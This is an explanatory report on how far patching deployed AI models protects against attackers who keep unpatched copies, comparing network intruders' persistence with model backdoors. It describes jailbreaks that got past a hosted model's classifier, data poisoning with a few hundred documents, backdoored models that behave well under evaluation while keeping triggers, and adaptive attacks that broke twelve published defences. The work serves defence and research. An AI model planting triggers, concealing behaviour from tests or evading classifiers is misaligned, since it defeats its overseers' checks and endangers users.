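# Can Patching Deployed AI Models Defend Against Attackers Who Keep a Copy?

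## What is a model patch, and what does it mean to keep a foothold?

A model patch is a change that a developer makes to a released AI model, or to the software around it, to stop a known failure. The term comes from ordinary software. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, defines patching as applying a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a capability. With AI models, the problem is usually that the model gives help its developer meant it to withhold, such as assistance with a cyberattack. The developer responds by retraining the model, tightening the filters around it or taking it offline.

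A patch changes only the copies of a model on which it is installed. If the developer controls every computer that holds a copy, one patch covers every user at once. But some models are available for anyone to download, and others could be stolen. Anyone who has such a copy can keep running the old version for as long as they like.

Security engineers face a similar problem in computer networks, where an intruder may stay inside after the owner has fixed the flaw that let them in. The intruder has kept a foothold, which broadly means anything that lets an attacker continue after the original weakness is fixed. A saved copy of an unpatched model seems to be a foothold of this kind, though an unusual one because it is outside the defender's own system.

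### Weights, safeguards and jailbreaks

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a program that runs them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against examples. The first and longest round of training gives the model most of its knowledge and takes most of the computing power. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, is cheap by comparison, and anyone who holds the weights can do it.

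Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers mostly do this with human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training shifts the weights towards the answers they prefer. Refusal is therefore stored in the same file of weights as everything else the model does. Teaching a model to refuse a question doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge needed to answer it.

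A safeguard classifier is an AI model, usually smaller than the main model and separate from it, that screens requests or answers and blocks the ones it classes as harmful. Because it runs separately, getting round the main model's refusals does not switch it off. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stressed this point in SecurityWeek when it responded to a researcher's findings about its model Claude Fable 5.

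A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaks are plentiful, and Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

A case from June 2026 went from refusal to jailbreak to patch in about three weeks. Attackers and defenders both have reason to ask Fable 5 to search a program for security holes, and Anthropic had set the model's classifiers to block many such requests, including some that were probably innocent. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting the model that got past the block. Fable 5 identified a number of software flaws for them and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more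 harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The output was fairly mild, since every other model that Anthropic tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

In between, on June 12, the US government responded to the Amazon findings by putting export controls on the model that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everybody and restored it on July 1. It could cut off everybody because no user had a copy to run instead. Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning one that runs on computers controlled by the developer (or, in this case, also by its cloud partners) and that users reach over a network.

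Model patches are less dependable than software patches, even under these favourable conditions. Anthropic says in the same post that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. This is partly because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so updates tend to follow new attacks. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant.

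### Where a developer can make a patch

A developer has five places to intervene once a model is in use:

- The weights. The developer can fine-tune the model on examples of the failure, or go back to an earlier version. OpenAI did the latter in April 2025, after outside evaluation found that an update of GPT-4o flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use this as their example of a reversible release.
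- The classifiers. Developers can retrain these without touching the model, and in either direction. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a loosening, which cut by about 85% the number of biology-related queries that the system handed to a less capable model.
- The system instructions, a text that whoever operates the model places ahead of the user's words to tell it how to behave. Rewriting them requires no training.
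- The accounts. An operator can watch for signs of misuse and cut off the people responsible, though some misuse is hard to detect and bans sometimes hit safety researchers.
- Withdrawal, in which the operator stops offering the model altogether.

A developer can ban accounts or shut down a service only if it, or a partner acting for it, runs the model. Classifiers and system instructions can be published alongside an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, but the developer can't force users to keep them. Casper and colleagues think filters are well worth releasing this way, but call them trivial to disable for a user who has the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same assessment. Such a user can also change or remove the system instructions. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing open-weight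 models with their safeguards removed, likewise says that controls on access and on inputs and outputs are unavailable against people who run the weights themselves. Four of the five safeguards can therefore be enforced only if the developer controls the machine.

That leaves the weights, the only place where a safeguard is copied along with the model. A downloaded copy keeps whatever safety training the model had that day unless its holder removes it, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to remove such training. The developer can later publish a corrected version but cannot replace the file on another person's disk. Bengio and colleagues write that hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt theirs.

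Each step of Souppaya and Scarfone's procedure for patching ordinary software assumes that whoever controls the machine wants the patch. They say an organisation should obtain the patch, test it, install it and confirm that it has taken effect. The organisation should then keep checking that no user or attacker has uninstalled the patch and that nobody has restored an unpatched version from a backup. The assumption holds for a hosted model, which the developer controls. It fails for a copy held by an attacker, because the patch is meant to stop the attacker, who plans to keep the unpatched version.

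### Closing a hole, evicting an intruder, recalling a product

People casually call any of these a "fix," and much confusion about patching comes from expecting one to do what another does.

A patch stops attackers from using the same flaw again, but it may not remove access they have already gained. Suppose an intruder gets into a company through a flaw in its mail server, and the company then installs a patch from the vendor. Before then, the intruder may have stolen passwords or left an implant, which is malicious software that keeps access to a machine open. Neither depends on the flaw, so the patch doesn't affect them.

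MITRE's *Evict*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques, defines eviction as removing an adversary from a computer network and lists 19 ways to do it, including locking accounts and revoking passwords. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, treats containment and eviction as distinct phases of incident response. Its *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) introduced a tool for planning those phases, on the grounds that defenders lacked a clear understanding of what proper eviction takes. Eviction matters most against an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled and well-funded intruder, often a state, that aims to stay inside a target for months or years. One such intruder reached its victims' networks through SolarWinds Orion, a network-management product, and Microsoft's Office 365. In *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored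 Threats*, Goldstein (2021) wrote that the guidance aimed to reduce the likelihood that the intruder "retains a foothold".

A recall concerns a product that has left its maker. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines recalling an AI system as any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Because the definition depends on the measure's aim, a recall may count as one in law and still miss most of the copies. Withdrawal is a separate term in the Act and covers only the stopping of further supply. The distinction hardly matters for a hosted model, since ending the service also takes the model away from its users. It matters a great deal for an open-weight model, because taking the file down does nothing to the copies already on other people's machines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3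 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote.

Eviction has no obvious counterpart for such copies either. The company with the compromised mail server owns the server, so as a last resort it can wipe and rebuild the machine, though doing so is expensive and disruptive. A developer has neither the right nor the means to wipe a stranger's computer.

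### Four attackers

How much a patch can do depends on the attacker's access to the model. Users of a hosted model have the least access, since they see only its inputs and outputs. Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model over the network, but the altered version stays on machines that the developer controls. A patch can end these users' access to a forbidden behaviour, but it cannot take back answers they have already saved. It also cannot undo distillation, the training of a new model on an existing model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that six China-based firms distilled American models on a large scale. Distillation produces an imitation, though, and does not give the attacker the original model's weights.

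An intruder inside a network or a training pipeline (the steps that turn data into a finished model) works on the defender's machines. In a network, the foothold may be an implant or a stolen password. In a training pipeline, it may be a model backdoor, which is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Open-weight models often pass through many developers, who each modify and redistribute the last version, and Casper and colleagues warn that this makes it easier for a single actor to insert a backdoor.

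Someone who steals a model's weights can copy the model to their own machines. Bengio and colleagues report that no such theft had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, but that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Stolen weights are valuable because closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and a thief has no reputation or customers to protect.

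Anyone who downloads open weights gets a copy without breaking in. Most downloaders are harmless, and many are researchers or companies with good reasons to run and adapt a model themselves. A malicious downloader is in the same technical position as a thief, and the term copy holder covers both. The two cases differ in what the developer could do beforehand. A developer who plans an open release knows that strangers will tamper with the model, and can test how well it resists tampering and train it to resist more. The developer of a hosted model may have relied heavily on classifiers and account checks, which don't protect a stolen copy. A stolen model could therefore be less protected than an open one, as well as more capable.

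| Attacker | Who controls the machine? | Does a patch reach it? | Can the developer see what the attacker does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | The developer or its cloud partner | Yes, for all users at once | Largely, through monitoring, though some misuse is hard to spot |
| Intruder in a network or training pipeline | The defender, with the intruder holding part of the control | Yes, but the foothold may outlast it | In principle, if the defender finds the traces |
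| Thief of weights | The thief | No | No |
| Downloader of open weights | The downloader | Only if the downloader chooses to install it | No, apart from download counts and what people publish |

The last two rows show the problem most clearly. A patch protects only the copies on which someone installs it, and the old weights keep working as before. But an attacker with an old copy may still want something from the updated model, or may lack the skill to remove the safeguards that came with the download, and most other people will be using the patched version. The question is how much a patch helps against someone who doesn't have to install it.

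## Why can an intruder outlast a fix to a system the defender owns?

Organisations that defend their own networks have an easier version of this problem. They own the machines, so they can patch, search, wipe or unplug them whenever they like. Yet intruders stay inside for months after the patch, because they needed the flaw only to get in.

### How one break-in becomes lasting access

CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), a joint report with the US National Security Agency and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes an attack on one victim almost day by day. The three agencies attribute the BRICKSTORM implant to intruders working for the Chinese state. On 11 April 2024 the intruders already had a web shell, a small hidden program that runs commands sent over the internet, on one of the victim's web servers. CISA doesn't know how they first reached that server or when they planted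 the web shell.

The same day, they logged in to a domain controller, a server that stores an organisation's accounts and checks passwords, and copied its database. They used the credentials of a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. On 12 April they used a second service account to reach another domain controller deeper in the network. They copied its database too, which gave them the credentials of an outside company that managed computer systems for the victim.

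They used those credentials to get into the server that ran the victim's virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. They installed the BRICKSTORM implant there and altered a startup file to run it whenever the server booted. They also took cryptographic keys from a server that confirms users' identities to other services. The implant gave them access until at least 3 September 2025, nearly 17 months after the first recorded login.

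Patching the web server at that point would have closed an entry point the intruders no longer needed. By then they had at least three other kinds of foothold, each of which needs its own remedy, as do the accounts that intruders often create for themselves.

| Foothold | Why a patch leaves it in place | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | The patch replaces the flawed code and does not search for other programs | Wiping the machine and reinstalling its software from a clean copy |
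| Stolen passwords and keys | They remain valid, and a login with them looks like an employee's | Replacing every one that the intruder could have seen |
| Accounts that the intruder created or took over | The system treats them like any other account | Checking all accounts and closing those that nobody can explain |
| Other machines on the network | They may never have had the flaw, so the patch doesn't apply to them | Searching the whole network, then cleaning each machine |

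*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes other, similar BRICKSTORM intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had handled since March 2025, many of them at law firms and technology companies. The intruders typically worked through one implant and kept two or more other compromised devices as backups. In at least one case they created an account to install BRICKSTORM and deleted it shortly afterwards. In at least two cases they cloned important servers, including ones that held passwords, and read the files from the clone without switching it on, so the server's security software never ran there and could not raise an alarm. These clones are the closest parallel in these cases to a stolen model, although they were still on the victims' own equipment.

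These intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average. The true average could well be longer, because the figure covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found. The intruders lasted this long partly because they preferred appliances, which are single-purpose devices such as firewalls and VPN gateways (a VPN lets staff connect to an internal network from outside). Ordinary monitoring software doesn't run on many of these devices, and security teams often leave them off their inventories. The intruders also avoided notice by sometimes removing their own implants, which investigators then found only in old backups.

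Long stays also make it hard to know what to patch. In many of Mandiant's cases, the victim kept its logs for less than 393 days, so the records of the original break-in were gone. Mandiant often could not tell how the intruders had got in, though in at least one case it established that they had exploited a previously unknown flaw.

Intruders may also act while the defender is cleaning up. Yoder and colleagues recovered one BRICKSTORM implant that the intruders had installed after the victim began its investigation. The intruders had set it to wait until a date months away before contacting them. A defender who cleans one machine at a time therefore risks giving the intruder time to move to another.

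### FIRESTARTER, an implant that survived the patch

Investigators rarely knew which hole the BRICKSTORM intruders had used, so most of those cases offer no clear comparison of before and after a fix. An attack on Cisco firewalls does offer one. A firewall controls traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so it is both exposed to attackers and useful to them.

In May 2024, Cisco patched two flaws in its firewall software that state-sponsored attackers were already exploiting, according to SecurityWeek's *US Federal Agency's Cisco Firewall Infected With 'Firestarter' Backdoor*. In September 2025, it patched two more that it linked to the same attack campaign. CISA's *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive dated 25 September, gave civilian federal agencies until the end of the next day to install the new fixes.

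This was too late for at least one agency. The attackers had already put an implant called FIRESTARTER on its firewall, at some unknown date before 25 September. The agency's fixes did not remove it, and in March 2026 the attackers used it to get back into the device without having to exploit either flaw again. The Record (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that CISA discovered the infection after its monitoring programme picked up suspicious connections on the agency's firewall. On 23 April, CISA (2026) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in a joint analysis that the implant can survive both patches and reboots.

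The attackers had other ways in besides FIRESTARTER. The Record reports that they also deployed Line Viper, malware that set up VPN connections that bypassed the device's login checks. It gave them access to the administrators' credentials, certificates and private keys stored on the firewall. They also used agency accounts that were no longer in use by anyone else. Even if the September update had erased FIRESTARTER, the attackers might still have been able to log in.

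Cisco says the mechanism that let the implant survive was in the base operating system, the layer of software underneath the firewall program. According to Cisco Talos, the company's threat research group, a device that reboots normally first signals its running programs to stop. FIRESTARTER responded to that signal by saving a copy of itself and adding the copy to the list of programs that run at startup, so it was running again after the reboot. It then restored the original list and deleted the saved copy, which left little on the disk for an investigator to find.

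Cutting the power defeats this mechanism because the device stops before it can send the signal, so the implant cannot save itself. FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told providers to unplug affected devices by 29 April and said a reboot was not enough. Federal agencies had until 30 April to do a similar hard reset.

Cisco's advisory lists unplugging the firewall as not recommended, because a sudden loss of power can corrupt the disk. The company strongly recommends reimaging instead: erasing the device and reinstalling its software from a clean copy, in this case a newer release. Cutting the power can deal with the implant until the owner can reimage the device. Stolen passwords can still work after either step, so Cisco tells owners of a compromised firewall to distrust its entire configuration and replace all its passwords, certificates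 and keys.

In its September directive, CISA warned that the same attackers had altered the permanent memory of some Cisco firewalls so their access would survive reboots and upgrades. It said that Firepower devices, a different Cisco line, had a startup check that would detect such changes. FIRESTARTER did not need to change that memory to infect Firepower devices. Agencies that had met all the September requirements still had to do a second round of checks in April.

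Those checks were imperfect too. Cisco published the name of a process that the implant was known to start, but cautioned that another version might use a different name. A legitimate process with the same name can also get stuck and cause a false alarm. Finding nothing suspicious therefore makes an infection less likely but doesn't rule it out, which is a good reason to reimage a device even when the evidence of infection is weak.

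### When a factory reset is not enough

Reimaging works only if it replaces everything the intruder could have changed, and a factory reset, which is a simpler operation, may not do that. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (2024), a joint advisory with the FBI and partners in four other countries, covers VPN gateways made by Ivanti. Attackers had been exploiting flaws in the gateways since at least December 2023.

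CISA's researchers installed a virtual version of the gateway on a closed network and attacked it through the known flaws. They gained root access (full control of the device) and could keep it through factory resets and upgrades. They stored what they needed on an encrypted part of the drive that the reset did not change and an owner could not easily inspect. Ivanti's integrity checker, which looks for altered files, reported none.

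Access that survives a factory reset has been shown only in a laboratory, though CISA says real attackers may be able to achieve it. There is stronger evidence that the checker can fail. During real incidents, CISA found web shells on gateways where the checker had reported no mismatched files. Attackers had also overwritten files and altered their timestamps to make the gateway look untouched. CISA advised assuming that a skilled attacker could remain on a reset device and lie dormant for any length of time.

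The advisory traces this to a basic design weakness. If software on a device can modify the tool that checks it, the owner cannot trust the result. The only way to be sure is to send the device back to its manufacturer. CISA urged organisations to consider whether to keep using the gateways.

For an owner who suspects a compromise, the advisory sets out an eviction in roughly this order:

1. Take the affected gateway offline and reimage it.
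2. Reset every credential that the intruder might have seen, for people and programs alike.
3. Find out whether the gateway could reach the organisation's central account directory, and assume that it gave the intruder access to that directory unless there is evidence against it.
4. Look through running processes, unusual logins and recent network connections for other footholds.

CISA adds that deleting the intruder's administrator accounts may not be enough, since the intruder may have other ways in. All this is much more work than installing an update. It also interrupts a service that staff use for their work, which helps explain why an organisation may only install the patch.

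### Why a patch can help attackers who missed the flaw

Publishing a patch can also help attackers who have not yet got in. Security engineers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers exploit it before the software's maker has released a fix. After the fix comes out, the flaw becomes an n-day, where n is the number of days since the release. An attacker who had never heard of the flaw can now compare the old and new versions of the program. The changed code is a strong hint about where the flaw was, and a skilled attacker can often use it to work out an attack.

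Releasing a patch may put unpatched machines in more danger than before, because more people then know how to attack them. Patched machines are no worse off. Vendors can't avoid the problem by keeping the patch secret, since the machines' owners have to be able to download it.

The same flaw can be a zero-day for one victim and an n-day for another. Cisco Talos calls the two 2025 flaws n-days in its account of FIRESTARTER, while CISA's September directive calls them zero-days. For the federal agency they were zero-days, because the attackers infected it before the emergency directive came out. Owners who put off installing the fixes were exposed to the same flaws as n-days.

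That risk remained six weeks later, when Cisco (2025) learned on 5 November of a new attack variant that could make devices with the two flaws restart unexpectedly and stop working for their users. The variant shows that attackers were still developing ways to exploit the flaws after a patch was available, but it is not direct evidence that they had compared the versions, because Cisco does not say how they devised it.

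CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* reports that several organisations thought they had applied the necessary updates but were still running versions below the minimum safe one. Temporary fixes are even weaker. Ivanti published interim protective measures for its gateways in January 2024, and attackers soon found a way around them.

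Owners are usually advised to patch quickly, and the Ivanti advisory recommends doing so within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure. But patching quickly can get in the way of evicting an intruder, because an owner who patches at once may conclude that the device is safe and never look for an implant. CISA's September directive tried to ensure both fast patching and a search for intruders on one group of Cisco firewalls. Agencies had to capture the contents of each device's memory and check them for signs of compromise before updating it. If they found any, they were to disconnect the device from the network but leave it switched on so that investigators could work on it. The checks and the updates were both due by the end of the following day.

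### Backdoors planted in a model's training

The closest equivalent to an implant in an AI model is a model backdoor. An attacker plants one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker needs no further access to the developer's computers, because anyone who knows the trigger can type it.

Removing the poisoned examples from the data keeps the next model from learning from them, but it doesn't change a model that already has. In this respect, the developer is like the agency that patched its firewall after FIRESTARTER was already on it.

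A model backdoor is in one way harder to remove than an implant, because it is part of the weights rather than a separate program that can be deleted. It is also hard to detect, since a test that doesn't include the trigger won't reveal it.

Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor from a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then put the models through standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, the planted behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them.

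In some instances, adversarial training made matters worse. The models became better at recognising their triggers, so they behaved well in evaluation while keeping the planted behaviour. A developer who looked only at the test results would have thought the training had worked. Ivanti's integrity checker failed in a fairly similar way, giving a clean result for a system that was still compromised.

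The researchers studied backdoors they had planted themselves in models from 2024 or earlier. The study shows that ordinary safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. It does not settle whether a method designed to remove backdoors would do better, or how easily an outsider could plant one.

### How much poison it takes

Developers train large models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where attackers can add their own. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would have made large models safer, since even 0.1% of their data is an impractical amount of text to plant.

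Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

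The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned documents the model had seen, and the amount of clean text made little difference.

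Gibberish is only a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues chose it mainly because they could measure it without further training. They also tried an attack closer to a jailbreak, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. They repeated some of these experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, a hosted model from OpenAI, through its public fine-tuning service.

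The result removes a reason to think that size alone protects today's leading models. It doesn't prove that 250 documents would be enough for them, because they are much larger than 13 billion parameters and go through more stages of training. It also suggests that poisoned data would be hard to find, since a developer would be looking for a few hundred documents among many millions.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, using one that made a model switch from English to German. After at least 1,700 more training steps, the trigger worked less often, but the decline was slow. Its speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Because they compared only three mixtures, they drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. Further training may therefore weaken a backdoor, but a developer can't rely on it to remove one.

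### Repairing a model with a backdoor

Targeted repair looks more promising. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) considers a plausible case in which a user reports one prompt to which the model gave an unsafe answer. The developer has the weights but not the poisoned data, and doesn't know whether the prompt contained a trigger or exposed an ordinary gap in the safety training.

Their method begins by searching the reported prompt for the trigger. It measures how strongly the model supports the unsafe answer with the quantity

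L = −Σ log P(tⱼ | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, t₁, t₂ and so on are the successive words or word fragments of the answer, and P is the probability that the model gives to each one after seeing everything before it. A low L means that the model finds the answer likely. The method then calculates how much L would change if each word of the prompt changed slightly. A trigger should stand out, because the attacker has trained the model to depend on it. A standard clustering procedure splits the words into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and the method treats the high-scoring group as the trigger.

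Gao and colleagues repair the model with a round of fine-tuning. They insert the suspected trigger into a range of other harmful requests and train the model to refuse them, along with the same requests without the trigger. Training a model only to refuse could damage it, so they add two penalties for changes from its behaviour before the repair. One applies to harmless prompts, and the other applies to harmful prompts without the trigger, to preserve whatever resistance to jailbreaks the model already had.

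They tested this on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the Llama model, they combined five ways of planting a backdoor with four ordinary tasks, such as classifying news articles and solving maths problems. The repair reduced the attack success rate from 91–99% to 0–5%. Ordinary fine-tuning, one of ten other methods they tried, left it at 78–99%. The repair lowered accuracy on the ordinary tasks by at most five percentage points.

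Further experiments on one of the tasks help explain why general safety training can fail. When Gao and colleagues left out the examples containing the trigger and trained the model to refuse harmful requests in general, the attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time. The model had learned to refuse in the cases it saw, which did not include the trigger. Removing both penalties almost eliminated the backdoor, but accuracy on the task dropped from about 93% to 49%.

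The method needs little data. Besides the reported failure, it used 300 clean examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones. With only 50 examples, the attack success rate was no more than 10%. The repair also worked even though between 9% and 19% of the words picked out in the search for the trigger were not part of it.

Gao and colleagues also designed attacks to defeat their own method, for instance by moving the trigger around the prompt or by using a described situation as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. The repair cut these attacks' success rates to 1% or 2%. The most revealing attack was a backdoor with two independent triggers. One round of repair might remove only the more prominent trigger, so the researchers ran a second round on the repaired model. For this test, they assumed that the reported prompt contained both triggers.

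A real attacker would have no reason to use both triggers in the same prompt. If someone reports a prompt with one trigger, the developer can't use it to find the other. Patcher is therefore closer to removing a known implant than to clearing an intruder out of a whole network.

The models were also small, and the researchers planted the backdoors during fine-tuning rather than in the first, longest round of training. They poisoned half of the fine-tuning data in the standard set-up, although they tried shares as low as 5%. This is very different from hiding 250 documents in the text of the public web. It is not yet known how well the method would work on a backdoor of that kind, or on a much larger model.

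A developer who can't find the trigger can take a more drastic step, similar to reimaging a computer, by going back to weights saved before the poisoned data entered training and retraining without that data. This should work if the developer can identify the bad data and has kept clean weights. If the poisoned data was in the first round of training, there may be no clean weights worth returning to, and starting again could cost as much as building a new model.

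Removing an intruder from a network or a backdoor from a model can therefore take months and may miss something. It is still possible because the defender controls the system that contains the foothold. An agency can unplug or discard its firewall, and a developer can keep altering its model's weights until the backdoor is gone. A defender can do neither to a copy of the model on somebody else's computer.

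## How well does patching work while the developer still runs the model?

Patching is most likely to work on a hosted model, because nobody can go back to the old version, not even the person who found the jailbreak. Users can still look for another jailbreak, so the value of a patch depends largely on how much harder it makes that search.

### The patch cycle

A developer that blocks jailbreaks with a safeguard classifier can patch it in five steps:

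1. Detect a jailbreak, through monitoring or a report from a user or researcher.
2. Generate variants of it. One example teaches a classifier fairly little, so a language model writes many more prompts in the same style that ask for other forbidden things.
3. Retrain the classifier on the jailbreak and its variants, along with ordinary requests that it should let through.
4. Check for false alarms by running the new classifier on harmless requests. If it blocks too many, the developer can make it less strict, at the risk of letting more attacks through.
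5. Deploy the new classifier for everyone.

The last step is much easier than with ordinary software. The developer of a hosted model doesn't have to wait for users to install the patch, and users never receive a copy of the new classifier to compare with the old one. They can still see which requests it blocks. Anthropic notifies Fable 5 users when this happens, which helps honest users but also lets attackers know that an attempt has failed.

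### How much a filter can learn from one example

The idea of relying on this cycle comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). Researchers had been trying to build models that would resist every jailbreak, but attackers publicly broke one of the best defences of the time within hours of its release. *Rapid Response* proposed accepting that some attacks would get through, then blocking each new type after seeing a handful of examples.

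The tests covered six known jailbreak strategies. Two use a second language model to refine a request or to steer a conversation towards a forbidden topic. Two disguise the request inside a harmless-looking task or in a code. The other two use instructions or long lists of examples to make the model more willing to comply.

For each strategy, the researchers prepared one set of attacks for the defences to learn from and two for testing. The first test set used the same strategy, and the second used an unseen variant of it, such as a different code. Each set used a different 100 forbidden requests, so a defence could not do well just by memorising topics.

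Each system under attack combined a main model with Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier that screens requests. The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. Another language model wrote 1,000 variants for each strategy, and the researchers compared five ways of using them.

| Defence | How it uses the known attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Retrains the safeguard classifier on them | Largest reduction in successful attacks, including unseen variants |
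| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match them | Strong against the same strategies, much weaker against unseen variants |
| Simple classifier | Learns from numerical summaries of the requests | Also much weaker against unseen variants |
| Worked examples | Shows the safeguard classifier the five known attacks most similar to each request | Held up better against unseen variants than text patterns did |
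| Added text | Attaches protective wording to each request | Gained little from the generated variants |

With just one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned classifier cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on unseen variants. The second figure is probably the better guide to practice, because an attacker whose jailbreak stops working is likely to try changing it.

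Much of the protection came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the observed examples, 12% of attacks succeeded across the two test sets. With 1,000 variants per strategy, about 1.3% did. Using the most capable model instead of the least capable to write the variants cut the success rate by roughly 40%, although the improvement was not steady from one model to the next. A developer can therefore improve a patch by using more computing power to create it.

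The fine-tuned classifier also caused only minimally more false alarms than the original on WildChat, a public collection of real requests to ChatGPT. But the researchers had included harmless requests from WildChat in the fine-tuning data, while the original classifier had probably not been trained on the collection. This training may partly explain why false alarms rose so little.

### Noticing the attack in the first place

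The cycle can't begin until the developer knows about a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can detect successful attacks afterwards, even if not in time to stop the answer. This is fairly reasonable, since people or a slower, more expensive model can review a conversation once it is over. In the experiments, though, the researchers used another language model to identify successful attacks and treated its results as correct, whereas a real developer will miss some attacks.

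*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on detection. Anthropic now has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. The assessment covers whether the user may have asked for something harmful, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

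On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. These figures rely on the stronger classifier's ratings, so they don't count misuse that both methods missed. The assessment also comes from the same model that a jailbreak has just manipulated, which is a good reason to use it only as an extra layer, as Anthropic does.

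Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse since June that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. It has also helped the company improve its other classifiers. This is how the patch cycle is meant to work, but it also shows that some large-scale misuse had been getting past the older methods.

Looking for attacks afterwards also requires records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks, even though the policy harms its relations with customers. Many victims of the BRICKSTORM implant no longer had records of the original break-in when they discovered the implant. A developer that learns of a jailbreak months later could have the same problem.

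Even quick detection may come too late when a single answer could directly cause serious damage, and Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone in such cases. Rapid response works better when an attacker needs the model's help over a long period, because cutting off access partway through can limit the operation. Zhang and colleagues describe one example, a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. Suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in attempts to break into roughly thirty organisations, and the model did most of the work.

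### Attackers who adapt

*Rapid Response* did not test its patches against attackers who could react to them. The researchers chose the unseen variants in advance to imitate what an attacker might try next. They acknowledge that someone who knew how the defence worked might design attacks around it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead kept the defences fixed and let the attackers adapt. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences and broke all of them, most with an attack success rate above 90%. Most of the original papers had reported rates close to zero.

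The difference came mainly from how hard the attackers tried. The original evaluations often reused old lists of attacks or ran standard attack programs unchanged. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues used automated methods that tried a prompt, scored the result, revised the prompt and repeated the process many times. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

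Most of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Others dealt with jailbreaks. The defences fell into four groups:

- Extra instructions to the model. On a standard list of attacks, the success rate against two such defences was as low as 1%. Adaptive attacks raised it above 95%.
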